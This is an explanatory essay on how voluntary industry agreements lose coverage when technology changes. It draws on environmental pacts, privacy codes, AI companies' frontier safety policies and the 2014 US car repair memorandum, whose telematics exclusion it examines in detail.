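# How voluntary industry agreements decay when the underlying technology changes

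## What is a voluntary industry agreement, and who holds the signatories to it?

A voluntary industry agreement is a public commitment by companies that no law required them to make. The companies that accept it are its signatories. Signatories have promised to cut pollution, to share repair data with independent garages, to limit how they track people online and, more recently, to test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), cites an inventory of more than 300 environmental agreements between industry and public authorities, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands.

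People write such promises for the technology of their day, such as chatbots or cookies, the small text files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The products then change while the text stays the same. An agreement's coverage is the share of the activity it was meant to govern that falls within its text and is carried out by its signatories. Compliance is whether signatories do what they promised in the cases where the promise applies, so a company can comply fully with an agreement that covers almost nothing.

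### Who writes the text

It helps to sort agreements by who wrote them, since the writer is usually also the one who can change them.

Some voluntary agreements are bargains between two sides. In 1995 German industry federations pledged to cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005, and the federal government said it would hold back new climate legislation in return. The other side can also be a private group. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2014) on car repair, two carmakers' associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Global Automakers, reached an agreement with AAIA and CARE, two independent repair trade groups that had been pressing for a law.

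Other agreements are codes that a trade body runs for its members. The Canadian chemical industry started one of the best known, Responsible Care, in 1984, and chemical associations in dozens of other countries later took it up. The Network Advertising Initiative runs a privacy code for online advertising companies.

A single company can also publish its own policy. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for testing its most capable models and adding safeguards as they improve. Other AI companies have similar documents, generally called frontier safety policies. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the label keeps moving to newer models. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter.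 The difference between an agent and a chatbot matters for any promise from 2023, because the language models of that time "were essentially chat interfaces", as Anthropic (2026) wrote when it revised its policy.

### Why companies sign, and what the other side gives up

A company that signs a voluntary agreement takes on costs, so it needs to gain something in return. *Voluntary Approaches*, a briefing from a group of European research institutes called the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, lists three possible gains for a firm that agrees to pollute less. First, it may use energy and materials better, or find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. Second, it may sell more or charge more because customers prefer a cleaner firm. Third, it may avoid the cost of a regulation that would otherwise be imposed. Together, these gains limit how much effort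 anyone can expect from a voluntary promise. The first two would often lead a profit-seeking firm to cut pollution without any agreement, so the Network concludes that a credible threat of regulation or legal liability is generally necessary to get anything extra.

Responsible Care provides a rough test of this, because the same programme started under different conditions in different countries. In Canada the industry faced boycotts, local anger and the prospect of new laws after a run of serious accidents at chemical plants. It adopted fairly ambitious codes, and from 1993 outside assessors checked each plant. The French industry joined in 1990 with no recent accident and no prospect of a new law. It only recommended the codes to its members, who reported on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque expected the French version to have little effect on pollution and thought the early monitoring data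 supported this. Two countries are a small sample, but the contrast is consistent with the economic argument.

The Canadian industry also wanted to repair its reputation with neighbours and customers. Over the years it added inspections and sanctions, because a statement of good intentions alone had not convinced them to trust it.

Companies may also want a common standard, so that the careful ones do not lose business to the careless. Anthropic says it hoped for a "race to the top", in which its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. (This is the company's own account of its influence, though the timing fits.)

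Speed is another reason to choose a voluntary agreement. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the text but might emerge quickly. Several European states chose agreements over laws for household waste for a similar reason. They did not know what was technically feasible and needed the industry's help to set a realistic target. A voluntary agreement can also serve as a draft for the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the AI companies' frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

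In a negotiated agreement, the other side also makes commitments. A government usually promises not to introduce a new law or tax unless the industry misses its target. The city of Rotterdam agreed to waive its claims for damages against companies that polluted the Rhine, so long as they met their contracts to cut toxic emissions. The American repair groups had campaigned for a repair law since 2001, according to their own *Frequently Asked Questions About the Right to Repair National Memorandum Of Understanding* (2014), but in the memorandum they agreed to oppose new state repair laws for a limited period.

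These concessions matter when an agreement becomes outdated. If the companies negotiated because of the threat of a law, a party that has dropped that threat has also lost its best means of getting the agreement renegotiated. One way to avoid this is to keep a legal backstop, meaning a law, or a credible prospect of one, that applies if the voluntary agreement fails. Denmark built one into a scheme for its heaviest energy users in the 1990s. Firms that promised to make certain energy-saving investments paid a reduced carbon tax, and those that failed to make them owed the full tax and had to repay what they had saved.

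A company's own policy involves no such exchange, and nobody outside the company has a counterpart's right to hold it to that policy.

### Who can enforce the promise

Quite often, nobody can hold the signatories to a voluntary agreement. Börkey and Lévêque found that the typical industry initiative had qualitative aims and no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. Even agreements with governments were mostly unenforceable. In a sample from seven European countries, 97% of the German agreements were not binding, because the German constitution does not let the government sign such deals with organised interests.

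A company that writes its own policy usually enforces it too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for an officer who oversees the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The company's board can change the text after consulting an oversight trust, and the company must publish the new version and record what changed. These checks make a breach harder to hide, but they all operate inside the company or at its invitation.

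A trade body can expel a member, but expulsion is an awkward sanction because the expelled company no longer has to follow the code, which then covers less of the industry. As of 1998, the Canadian chemical association had never used its power to expel members.

Some agreements go further and set up a panel to hear disputes. Under the 2014 car repair memorandum, a garage or car owner who could not get repair information complained to the manufacturer in writing, and the manufacturer had thirty days to fix the problem. An unsatisfied complainant could appeal to a panel of five, made up of two members from each side and an independent mediator as chair. If the panel's decision did not settle the matter, the complainant could pursue any available legal measures.

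Courts can enforce the promise when it is a contract. The Dutch government first signed a declaration of intent with the trade association, which had no legal force. To make the commitments enforceable, it then signed separate contracts with individual firms, which could make a firm liable in a civil court. About 90% of the Dutch agreements in the seven-country sample were binding. Even so, 114 of the 125 firms in the chemical industry took part.

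In the United States, companies can also be held to a voluntary agreement where nobody signed a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets out the usual test, which requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. A company that tells the public it follows a code but does not can meet that test. The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* applied this reasoning to the safety commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. Many of them were vague, but a promise to carry out internal and external testing was definite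 enough to act on at once. The states have almost the same power under their own laws.

In the best-known case, Google agreed in 2012 to pay $22.5 million after the FTC charged that it had placed advertising cookies on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser, despite telling them it would not. The FTC also cited Google's claim that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code requires members to disclose how they collect data. But the penalty was for violating an order that Google had accepted from the FTC the year before, which makes the case a somewhat weaker precedent for companies under no such order.

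The FTC has also been slow to act at times. American firms could certify that they followed a set of privacy principles agreed with the European Union, and the FTC had said it would treat violations as deception. A 2004 report for the European Commission found frequent and sometimes flagrant violations. The FTC did not announce its first case until the summer of 2009, according to *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* by the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein.

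The FTC still uses this power against AI companies. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, finds that the agency pursues concrete false statements about what AI products can do but declines to restrict AI tools merely because someone might misuse them. In October 2026, the consultant Markus Brinsa wrote in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence.

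This power lets the FTC act against a company that has broken a promise, but not one whose promise has ceased to apply, as can happen when an agreement ages. Suppose a company says it will not place tracking cookies, and later starts recognising visitors by their devices' particular settings instead. Its statement about cookies is still true. The FTC can enforce pledges "for what they are", in Kelley Drye's phrase, but it cannot enforce what they would have said if their drafters had foreseen the next technology.

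This limit is not entirely clear, because the FTC looks at implied claims and at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. If the cookie promise led people to believe that the company did not track them at all, the agency might still have a case. Much then depends on the scope clause, which specifies the products, data, models or activities the agreement covers. A broad, loosely worded promise gives the agency more grounds for a case than a precise technical one.

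Liability for new products would not extend a testing pledge to a model that the pledge's text leaves out either. *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan, argues that a company's consumer protection liability extends to what its AI agents do. That may help a consumer whom an agent has misled.

Binding law has the same weakness. Hoofnagle (2011), in *Can Privacy Self-Regulation Work for Consumers?*, describes data brokers who sold information very similar to credit reports, to the same kinds of buyers, while much of their business stayed outside the credit reporting statute.

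### Three different things that people call failure

The cookie promise can go wrong in three ways. It is non-compliance if the company places the cookies anyway, as the FTC alleged Google did. The agreement loses coverage if the company switches to a tracking method that the promise does not mention, even though the company is still complying with the promise as written. It is revision if the company deletes the promise from its website or rewrites it.

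Non-compliance and lost coverage call for different remedies. Inspections and penalties can reduce non-compliance, but they don't help with lost coverage, since an inspector who checks for cookies will find none. Lost coverage needs a new text or a law. Revision can therefore strengthen an agreement, but it can also weaken or only clarify it, and one has to compare the two versions to know which. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for instance, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whereas version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

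Low coverage alone also does not prove that an agreement has decayed. From the start, the signatories to the German climate agreement accounted for a little over 70% of industrial energy use, whereas an energy tax would have covered all of it. Showing that an agreement has lost coverage requires measurements at two dates, or at least a clear account of what it covered when the companies signed. Coverage can also fall without any change in the technology, if members leave or new competitors never join.

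The German agreement was weak from the start, which is easy to confuse with being weakened by later changes in technology. By the Research Network's account, German industry had already achieved about 80% of its 2005 target when it announced the target, largely because so much East German industry had closed or restructured after 1990. The companies could therefore keep their promise in full while changing very little.

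## How can an agreement lose coverage while its text stays the same?

Suppose carmakers promise to give independent garages all the repair data a mechanic can read through a socket in the car. When they sign, nearly all repair data comes through that socket. A few years later, new cars send some of their data wirelessly to the manufacturer, and a mechanic using the socket cannot see it. The carmakers have kept their promise, but the garages can now do fewer repairs.

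An agreement can lose coverage without anyone acting in bad faith. The drafters wanted to govern repair, and they described it by the equipment then in use so that everyone would know exactly what to hand over. Engineers later adopted better equipment for ordinary commercial reasons, and repair moved to that equipment, but nobody rewrote the text.

### Four ways to lose coverage

The carmakers' promise lost coverage because its scope clause named a technology that manufacturers were abandoning. Lawyers often illustrate the problem with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) imagines hover cars that are as noisy and dirty as other cars but fly above the park, so the rule may not cover them.

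The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers who have an impairment that "limits" a major life activity. Genetic tests then let employers learn that a healthy applicant was likely to fall ill years later. The Supreme Court had read the present tense of "limits" as excluding future disabilities, so as the law stood in 2007, such an applicant probably had no remedy.

Coverage also falls when new companies enter the market and never sign. A change in technology can bring them in, since a firm with no experience of the old product may still be able to compete on the new one. These companies may have less reason to sign than the first signatories had, for example if the first signatories were trying to head off a law that now seems less likely.

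Many duties take effect only after a specific event, such as a product's release or a test result. A promise to test each product before release works well while products come out once a year in numbered versions. If the company uses a product inside its own business for a year before selling it, the test comes after much of the risk. If it changes the product slightly every week, there may be no event that anyone would call a release.

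A test can go out of date, and so can a threshold, the stated level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards are due. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress imposed heavier duties on states the further they exceeded the federal ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. It tied the duties to that limit even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the way it was measured. The scale of duties no longer matched the agency's view of unsafe air, and extensive litigation followed. Although the pollutant in that case had not changed, a voluntary safety test can fail in a similar way if it checks for a danger that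 new products no longer pose and misses one that they do.

### Measuring the loss

Two shares are enough for a rough measure of coverage:

Coverage = signatories' share of the activity × the share of their activity that falls within the text

Multiplying the result by the rate of compliance gives the share of the activity that the agreement protects. The following figures are invented, and the signatories' share of car sales stands in for their share of repairs.

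| | At signing | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories' share of car sales | 90% | 90% |
| Repairs that need wireless-only data | 2% | 30% |
| Repairs within the text | 98% | 70% |
| **Coverage** | **88%** | **63%** |
| Compliance | 80% | 80% |
| **Repairs actually protected** | **71%** | **50%** |

In this example, no company joined, left or behaved worse, yet the agreement lost more than a quarter of its coverage. Even with perfect compliance in the later period, it would protect only 63% of repairs, less than the 71% it protected at the start, when signatories failed to meet one duty in five.

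The losses also compound. If a new carmaker that never signed took enough sales to cut the signatories' share to 75%, coverage would fall to about 53% and protection to 42%.

Late triggers and outdated tests are harder to fit into the formula. The text still formally covers a product that passes a useless test, but a careful count would treat that product as uncovered. Otherwise the measure will overstate coverage where the agreement has stopped working.

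More fundamentally, the calculation depends on what the agreement was meant to govern, and people can disagree about that. Bennett Moses points out that a ban on vehicles in the park might be meant to keep the park quiet, protect the environment or get the rule-maker re-elected, and it fits each goal differently. A carmaker could argue that the promise was only ever about data from the socket. On that reading, coverage is still 90% and nothing has decayed. Anyone who claims a loss of coverage therefore needs evidence of the original purpose, such as the preamble or what the parties said when they signed.

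The loss appears slowly when products last a long time. Suppose every new car has the wireless feature from now on, and drivers replace one fifteenth of all cars each year, oldest first. A third of the cars on the road would have the feature after five years, and all of them would after fifteen. (If drivers replaced cars at random instead, the figure after five years would be 29%.) If drivers replace the oldest cars first and repairs are spread evenly over the fleet, the rise from 2% to 30% in the table would take a little over four years.

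This lag can mislead people who watch only the total. Coverage looks healthy in the first year or two, even though every new car is already adding to the later loss. The share of *new* products that fall within the text is a better early warning. Software has almost no such lag, since a company can change how a website or app works for all its users in a single update.

### Why drafters cannot write for the next technology

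Drafters could choose broader words at the outset, which helps to some extent but makes the rule harder to apply. If a park authority banned disturbing noise instead of vehicles, the rule would cover noisy hover cars, but a visitor can tell whether something is a vehicle more easily than whether it will disturb people. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, find the same tension in binding law and in self-regulation. Rules need flexibility to keep up with the technology, while the companies under them need predictability. A company deciding whether to sign has a good reason to ask for precise technical terms, which are the terms most likely to go out of date.

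Careful definitions do not remove the problem either. Bennett Moses draws on the philosopher Waismann, who argued that a case can always arise that a definition fails to settle. Before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. After IVF, these could be two different women, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" became unclear even though its wording had not changed.

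In Bennett Moses's theory, an invention can cause trouble for existing rules when it lets people do something new, or do an old thing by a new means. Electric windows don't cause this trouble, because a car that has them is still a vehicle. Inventions that do can create a need for entirely new rules, make it uncertain how the old ones apply, leave the old ones too broad or too narrow, or remove the reason for having them. This suggests that a voluntary agreement's loss of coverage will often begin as an argument about whether the old words apply to the new product, though some of those arguments end with the product still covered.

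Brownsword's *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) distinguishes rules that new technology shows to be unsuitable from gaps where no rule exists. Gaps can last a long time even when everyone can see them. The first child conceived by IVF was born in 1978, but Britain did not pass its law on the practice until 1990.

Economists who study agreements with gaps call them incomplete contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) note that the parties to a contract often cannot specify everything that might happen, and examine whether they could fill the gaps by including a procedure for revising the terms. They conclude that this works only within severe limits, because the parties can always agree to negotiate a new contract and so are not bound by a procedure that both want to avoid.

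If a contract does not settle a question, someone still has to decide it. Hart (2018), in his Nobel lecture, describes a power plant that depends on one coal mine and turns out to need coal with less ash. The contract does not cover this, so the mine's owner may decide what coal to dig and can demand a very high price for switching. Hart and the economist Sanford Grossman called the power to decide in such cases the residual right of control, and essentially defined ownership as having it.

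The theory predicts that when a new technology falls outside the text of a voluntary agreement, its owner decides who may use it and on what terms. A carmaker that owns the servers receiving wireless data can share the data, sell it or keep it, and a garage has to bargain for something it used to get under the agreement. The gap therefore favours the signatory, which usually owns the new technology. The gap can also do harm before any bargaining begins. Hart's power plant may avoid depending on the mine because it fears the mine's later demands, and a garage might hesitate to buy tools or train staff for the same reason.

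The comparison is not exact. Hart's power plant has a contract, so it is in a stronger position than the other side of an unenforceable agreement.

### Why nobody updates the text

The parties could close a gap by amending the agreement, but they often fail to, and one explanation is that institutions are slow. Marchant and colleagues call this the pacing problem and attribute it both to rules that assume technology and society won't change, as the ozone provisions did, and to legislatures, agencies and courts taking longer to act. When Marchant and colleagues wrote, every American environmental statute was overdue for renewal by Congress. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, an appeals court remarked in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, an eternity in the computer industry.

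If slowness is the main cause, coverage should fall furthest where technology changes fastest and where the most people must approve an amendment. Voluntary agreements should then do better than laws, since a few companies can change a text without waiting for a parliament. Gary Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) makes this argument for soft law, which includes voluntary agreements, government guidelines and other norms that nobody can directly enforce. Marchant recalls people insisting around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to it fifteen years later.

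People can change voluntary agreements quickly, which is the best theoretical reason to doubt that these agreements decay more than other rules. But they may not want to change them. Marchant also reports that, of 634 soft law programmes on AI, about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. This figure does not measure how many programmes went out of date, but it suggests that in most cases nobody outside the programme could demand an update.

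Political scientists use the word "drift" for a change in what a rule achieves when the world changes but the rule's text does not. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, applied the term to American social programmes. Most had survived attempts to cut them, but work and family life had changed so much since the 1970s that the programmes protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. Hacker argued that many of these mismatches lasted because opponents of the programmes stopped anyone from adapting them. Other scholars had treated the mismatches as accidents of social change, and Hacker accepted that some were.

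Hacker's main example is a law on employee benefits that Congress passed in 1974. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Most plans at the time came from insurers, which spread medical risks across many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans, which the states could not regulate. From then on they "needed only to prevent revision" of the clause, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength and how hard it is to pass any law in the American system.

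This kind of drift requires someone who can block an update, because otherwise the people who lose from the gap would have the text changed. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen describe a case where a party blocked an update by doing nothing. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats to match, and so kept the advantage the old districts gave it.

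Signing a negotiated voluntary agreement usually gives each side a veto over changes to its terms, though review dates and similar clauses can weaken it. If the other side asks to extend the agreement to a new technology, the signatories hardly need to lobby against the change, because they can decline and keep complying with the existing text.

Signatories may benefit when an agreement loses coverage, because their obligations shrink while their reputation for keeping promises stays intact. They may still want the agreement to survive, since they can point to it when a legislator proposes a law. Mahoney and Thelen use the term "parasitic symbionts" for actors who benefit from an institution while working against its purpose. Such actors follow the letter of the rules but violate their spirit. In one of their examples, con men in Kenya sold forged land documents to people who trusted the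 new system of land records. Each fraud relied on that trust and also weakened it. Similarly, an agreement that covers very little could lose its value to the signatories once regulators notice.

Other people come to depend on the gap too. Galvin and Hacker, who studied drift in labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, argue that it creates new interests and alliances, which then shape any later reform. A firm that sells access to wireless repair data, for instance, could lose its business if the carmakers began giving the data away.

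The two accounts of drift disagree about where it is most likely. Hacker expects it where new rules are hard to pass and the people who run a policy have too little discretion to stretch the old ones to fit new conditions. Mahoney and Thelen adapt this scheme but expect drift where discretion is high, apparently because they include neglect by enforcers, such as the uneven application of workplace safety law under different American presidents. Such neglect is a compliance problem, since the rules still cover the cases where they go unenforced, so Hacker's account fits loss of coverage better.

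If Hacker's scheme for welfare programmes also applies to private agreements, drift should mostly affect texts that are precise and that several parties must agree to change. A company that publishes its own policy can reinterpret or rewrite it at will, so the scheme predicts open revision instead of drift. The policy need not become outdated, though the company may weaken it.

The history of an outdated agreement can show whether the parties were slow to update it or someone blocked the change. If the parties are merely slow, the update eventually arrives without opposition. In 1970, for example, American rule-makers added computer data to a list of discoverable evidence that dated from the 1930s and mentioned only items such as papers, books and photographs. If someone is blocking the update, there should be a record of the proposal and of who resisted it, and the gap should persist long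 after everyone knows about it.

It is harder to tell whether a company adopted a technology *because* the agreement did not cover it. Bennett Moses contrasts tax loopholes, which lawyers design to escape a rule, with inventions such as railways and the internet, which people developed for other reasons. The employers in Hacker's example used a loophole without any new technology. A carmaker's wireless link could be partly both, if engineers wanted it for good reasons and managers also liked its effect on independent garages.

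### When technology widens coverage

These theories also allow coverage to grow. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of a potential carcinogen. The ban came to cover far more than Congress had intended, as Marchant and colleagues recount, and it became less useful. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress didn't change the law until 1996.

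New technology can also make conduct easier to check, which lets people make agreements about it. An article on VoxEU about Hart's work gives the example of trucking firms. A firm that owned a truck could not easily write a contract about how hard a driver drove it until on-board computers solved the problem. A company's promise about how it handles data could likewise mean more once the systems involved keep reliable logs.

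Enforcers sometimes extend an old text to cover more than its drafters expected. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress created a deliberately weak agency to fight job discrimination in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world. But this takes an enforcer with some independence and a court willing to read the text broadly, and few voluntary agreements have either.

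Drafters can also write a scope clause whose coverage changes without an amendment. A promise about frontier models, for instance, covers each new generation. Such a clause avoids naming a technology that will disappear, but it stops covering last year's most advanced product when a better one appears, even though the older product is as dangerous as before and probably cheaper and used by more people.

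## What happened to the car repair agreement when vehicle data went wireless?

The American car repair agreement of 2014 resembles the hypothetical promise about the socket, except that its drafters already knew that cars and their manufacturers had begun to exchange data wirelessly, which the trade calls telematics. They wrote a clause that excluded most telematics, and carmakers and garages still disagree about how much that matters.

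### The deal of January 2014

A mechanic usually starts by plugging a diagnostic tool into a port inside the car to read its error codes, according to *Vehicle Repair* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress. After the repair, the mechanic may need the tool again to make the car's software recognise a new part. Carmakers control the codes, the manuals and much of the software, and they also license the dealerships that compete with independent garages for repair work.

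The garages' campaign for a right to this information began in 2001, but Congress had still not passed a repair law when GAO reported. Massachusetts acted first, with a bill its legislature passed in the summer of 2012. That November, the state's voters approved their own version, which required carmakers to give garages and car owners the same repair data as dealers for cars from model year 2002 onward. A carmaker that didn't comply could not sell new cars in the state after model year 2015. The legislature merged the two laws in 2013.

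On 15 January 2014, AAIA, CARE, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Global Automakers signed the memorandum that extended the main terms to all fifty states. Individual carmakers joined by sending letters of endorsement.

The agreement's central requirement is that garages and car owners get the same access as dealers. A carmaker must sell them the diagnostic and repair information in its dealers' online system, "in the same form and manner and to the same extent" as dealers get it. It must also sell them diagnostic tools with the same capabilities as dealers' tools. Prices must be "fair and reasonable", which the agreement defines only by listing factors to consider, such as what dealers pay, what other manufacturers charge and what garages can afford.

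From model year 2018, carmakers also had to support a standard way of connecting to the car, so that a garage could use an ordinary computer instead of a special machine for each brand. The computer could connect through a device that met one of two published standards, or through a common connection such as a USB port. A carmaker could also build the whole information system into the car. The drafters allowed for "any successor" to the two standards, so the clause could cover better connectors. But all the options seem to depend on the mechanic having the car at hand.

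The memorandum let carmakers keep their trade secrets. They could also withhold the information mechanics need to reset anti-theft systems, as long as garages could get it through a separate, secure channel. The memorandum did not cover motorcycles or vehicles over 14,000 pounds, though a second memorandum in 2015 covered commercial vehicles.

In return, the repair groups promised to oppose new state repair laws until carmakers had fully introduced the standard connection or until 2 January 2019, whichever came first, as long as the carmakers kept to the deal. If a state passed a repair law anyway, any carmaker could withdraw its endorsement of the agreement for that state.

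The parties agreed to meet at least twice a year, and any of them could call a special meeting if it thought changed circumstances had made the agreement unworkable. These provisions were sensible for an agreement that might go out of date, but the parties could amend it only by mutual consent, so the carmakers' associations could veto any extension to new technology. The main remedy for a breach was the complaints procedure and its five-person panel, and GAO describes the memorandum as non-binding.

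### The clause on wireless data

Clause 2(e) begins with an exception, followed by a broad exclusion. Under the exclusion, "nothing in this agreement shall apply to telematics services" or to any other remote or information service, "diagnostic or otherwise", that sends data to or from the car over a mobile network. Examples in the text include remote diagnostics, navigation and automatic crash notification.

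The exception brings back "telematics diagnostic and repair information", but only if the information meets all of these conditions:

- it is "provided to dealers";
- it is "necessary to diagnose and repair a customer's vehicle";
- it is "not otherwise available to an independent repair facility" through the standard connection.

A garage can demand data that a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer only when the dealer has the data, the repair needs it and the port doesn't provide it. Suppose a car detects a failing battery overnight and sends the fault code to its manufacturer. If a mechanic could read the same code through the port, the garage has no claim to the wireless copy, even if the dealer gets one. Nor does it have a claim if the code exists only on the manufacturer's servers and the dealer doesn't receive it.

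The drafters named wireless data in the clause and agreed to leave most of it out, and trade journalists pointed out the gap within weeks of the signing. The clause is therefore weak evidence that drafters cannot foresee the next technology.

The exclusion mattered less in 2014, when fewer cars sent such data. By model year 2023, almost all new vehicles sold in the United States sent some data to the manufacturer, according to the carmakers that GAO interviewed. The share of all cars on the road must have been lower, since Americans keep their cars for many years. Nobody had changed the exclusion, but it now applied to nearly every new car. Whether the agreement lost coverage, by the measure set out earlier, depends on how much of the repair business moved with the data.

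### New laws in Massachusetts and Maine

In November 2020, less than two years after the repair groups' promise to oppose state laws had expired, Massachusetts voted again. Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* puts the share in favour at 74%. Starting with model year 2022, the new Data Access Law requires any car with a telematics system to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" through which owners and the garages they choose can get repair data directly. The memorandum entitled garages to roughly what the manufacturer gave its dealers, whereas the law tries to stop the manufacturer from deciding what garages can get.

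The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, formed when the two carmakers' associations merged, sued almost at once. According to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026), the Alliance argues that no open platform across all makes exists. Until one does, it says, the law in effect stops carmakers from controlling who can access a vehicle's systems, which conflicts with their duties under federal safety law.

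The Massachusetts attorney general replied that carmakers could comply by switching telematics off. The *Attorney General's Supplemental Brief on Post-Trial Evidence* (2022) cited Subaru and Kia, which had disabled the systems in cars from model year 2022 onwards. This was useful evidence that compliance was possible, but drivers lost features such as automatic crash reporting, and garages received no wireless repair data because the cars no longer sent any.

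A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in February 2025. The judge read the law narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, and also held that the Alliance had no standing to sue for all manufacturers. The Alliance appealed. At the hearing in February 2026, one appeal judge was "troubled" by the suggestion that carmakers should switch the systems off, and the court urged the two sides to try mediation. The attorney general declined, partly because she had no power to amend a statute. Bigelow and Wilson (2026) reported in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* that the court had still not ruled by 24 August 2026, almost six years after the vote.

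Maine voters approved a similar law in November 2023, with 84% in favour according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The carmakers sued there too, in January 2025. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Complaint* argues that nobody can comply, because the law relies on an "independent entity" to manage access to the data and no such body exists. In January 2026 the governor vetoed a bill that would have changed the law substantially. In April she signed a milder one, which largely keeps the duty to share telematics data, creates a commission to oversee compliance and gives carmakers until 1 September 2027 to introduce the platforms. In August the Alliance told the court that it would continue its challenge.

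Both laws cover far more wireless data than the memorandum, which excluded a technology that was about to spread to nearly every new car. But they require a platform that carmakers say nobody has built, and so far the laws have had little practical effect.

### The industry's second promise

In July 2023, four months before the Maine vote, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation signed a new national commitment with two repair groups. According to GAO, the commitment reaffirms the memorandum's principles and makes clear that they apply to electric and hybrid cars. It also commits carmakers to provide telematics data that garages need for diagnosis and repair and cannot get any other way. An industry panel would review data access problems, and a working group would follow changes in vehicle technology. The parties would revisit the text every year and update it where appropriate.

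On paper, the industry did what critics of ageing agreements ask for. It revisited its old agreement, clarified it and set a date for the next review.

The repair groups that signed were the Automotive Service Association and the Society of Collision Repair Specialists. The two groups that had negotiated the original deal, CARE and AAIA (by then the Auto Care Association), did not sign. The Auto Care Association wanted a federal law instead. Its president told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that without one the independent trade would "cease to exist in any meaningful way" (Hanvey, 2026, *Testimony of Bill Hanvey*).

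The groups' members may have different interests. Only about a third of dealerships have a body shop, so collision specialists have less to fear from a carmaker that steers drivers to its dealers than garages that do oil changes and brakes. Those garages compete with every dealership in town. This doesn't explain everything, since the Automotive Service Association is not just for body shops. But the carmakers reached their new agreement without the groups that had pressed them hardest.

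### Do garages already get the wireless data they need?

Carmakers argue that the repair problem is already solved because both agreements require them to share telematics data when it is needed for a repair and not otherwise available. Critics respond that the obligation is narrow and unenforceable, and that manufacturers still control access.

GAO's study is the best neutral evidence on this. GAO interviewed 51 organisations and businesses, including eight carmakers, ten independent repair associations and four independent garages. It did not select them at random. It finished in early 2024, so the answers describe the market at that time.

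All eight carmakers said that nobody yet needed telematics data to diagnose or repair a car, because the port inside the vehicle supplied all the necessary data. Eleven of the fourteen independent repair groups and garages agreed, which is fairly strong evidence because they had good reason to claim otherwise. Six carmakers also said that they gave their dealers no telematics data. The other two gave dealers some repair data and gave garages similar access.

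The same answers also show how little the exception in clause 2(e) requires. If dealers mostly don't receive the data, repairs don't need it and the port supplies the same information, then almost no wireless data meets the conditions. A carmaker can withhold it and still comply fully. The exception would matter mainly if repair data stopped coming through the port. All eight carmakers told GAO that they would then keep sharing the data, however it was transmitted. Eight of the fourteen independents worried about relying on this because the agreements are voluntary.

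Equal treatment with dealers is also a less useful standard than it was in 2014. It works well when the dealer diagnoses the fault, because an independent garage can then ask for whatever the dealer has. With telematics, the manufacturer can itself detect that a car is due for an oil change and send the driver the name of a nearby dealership. The dealer is then likely to get the customer, even if it has received no data that the garage could ask for. Ten of the fourteen independents raised this worry with GAO.

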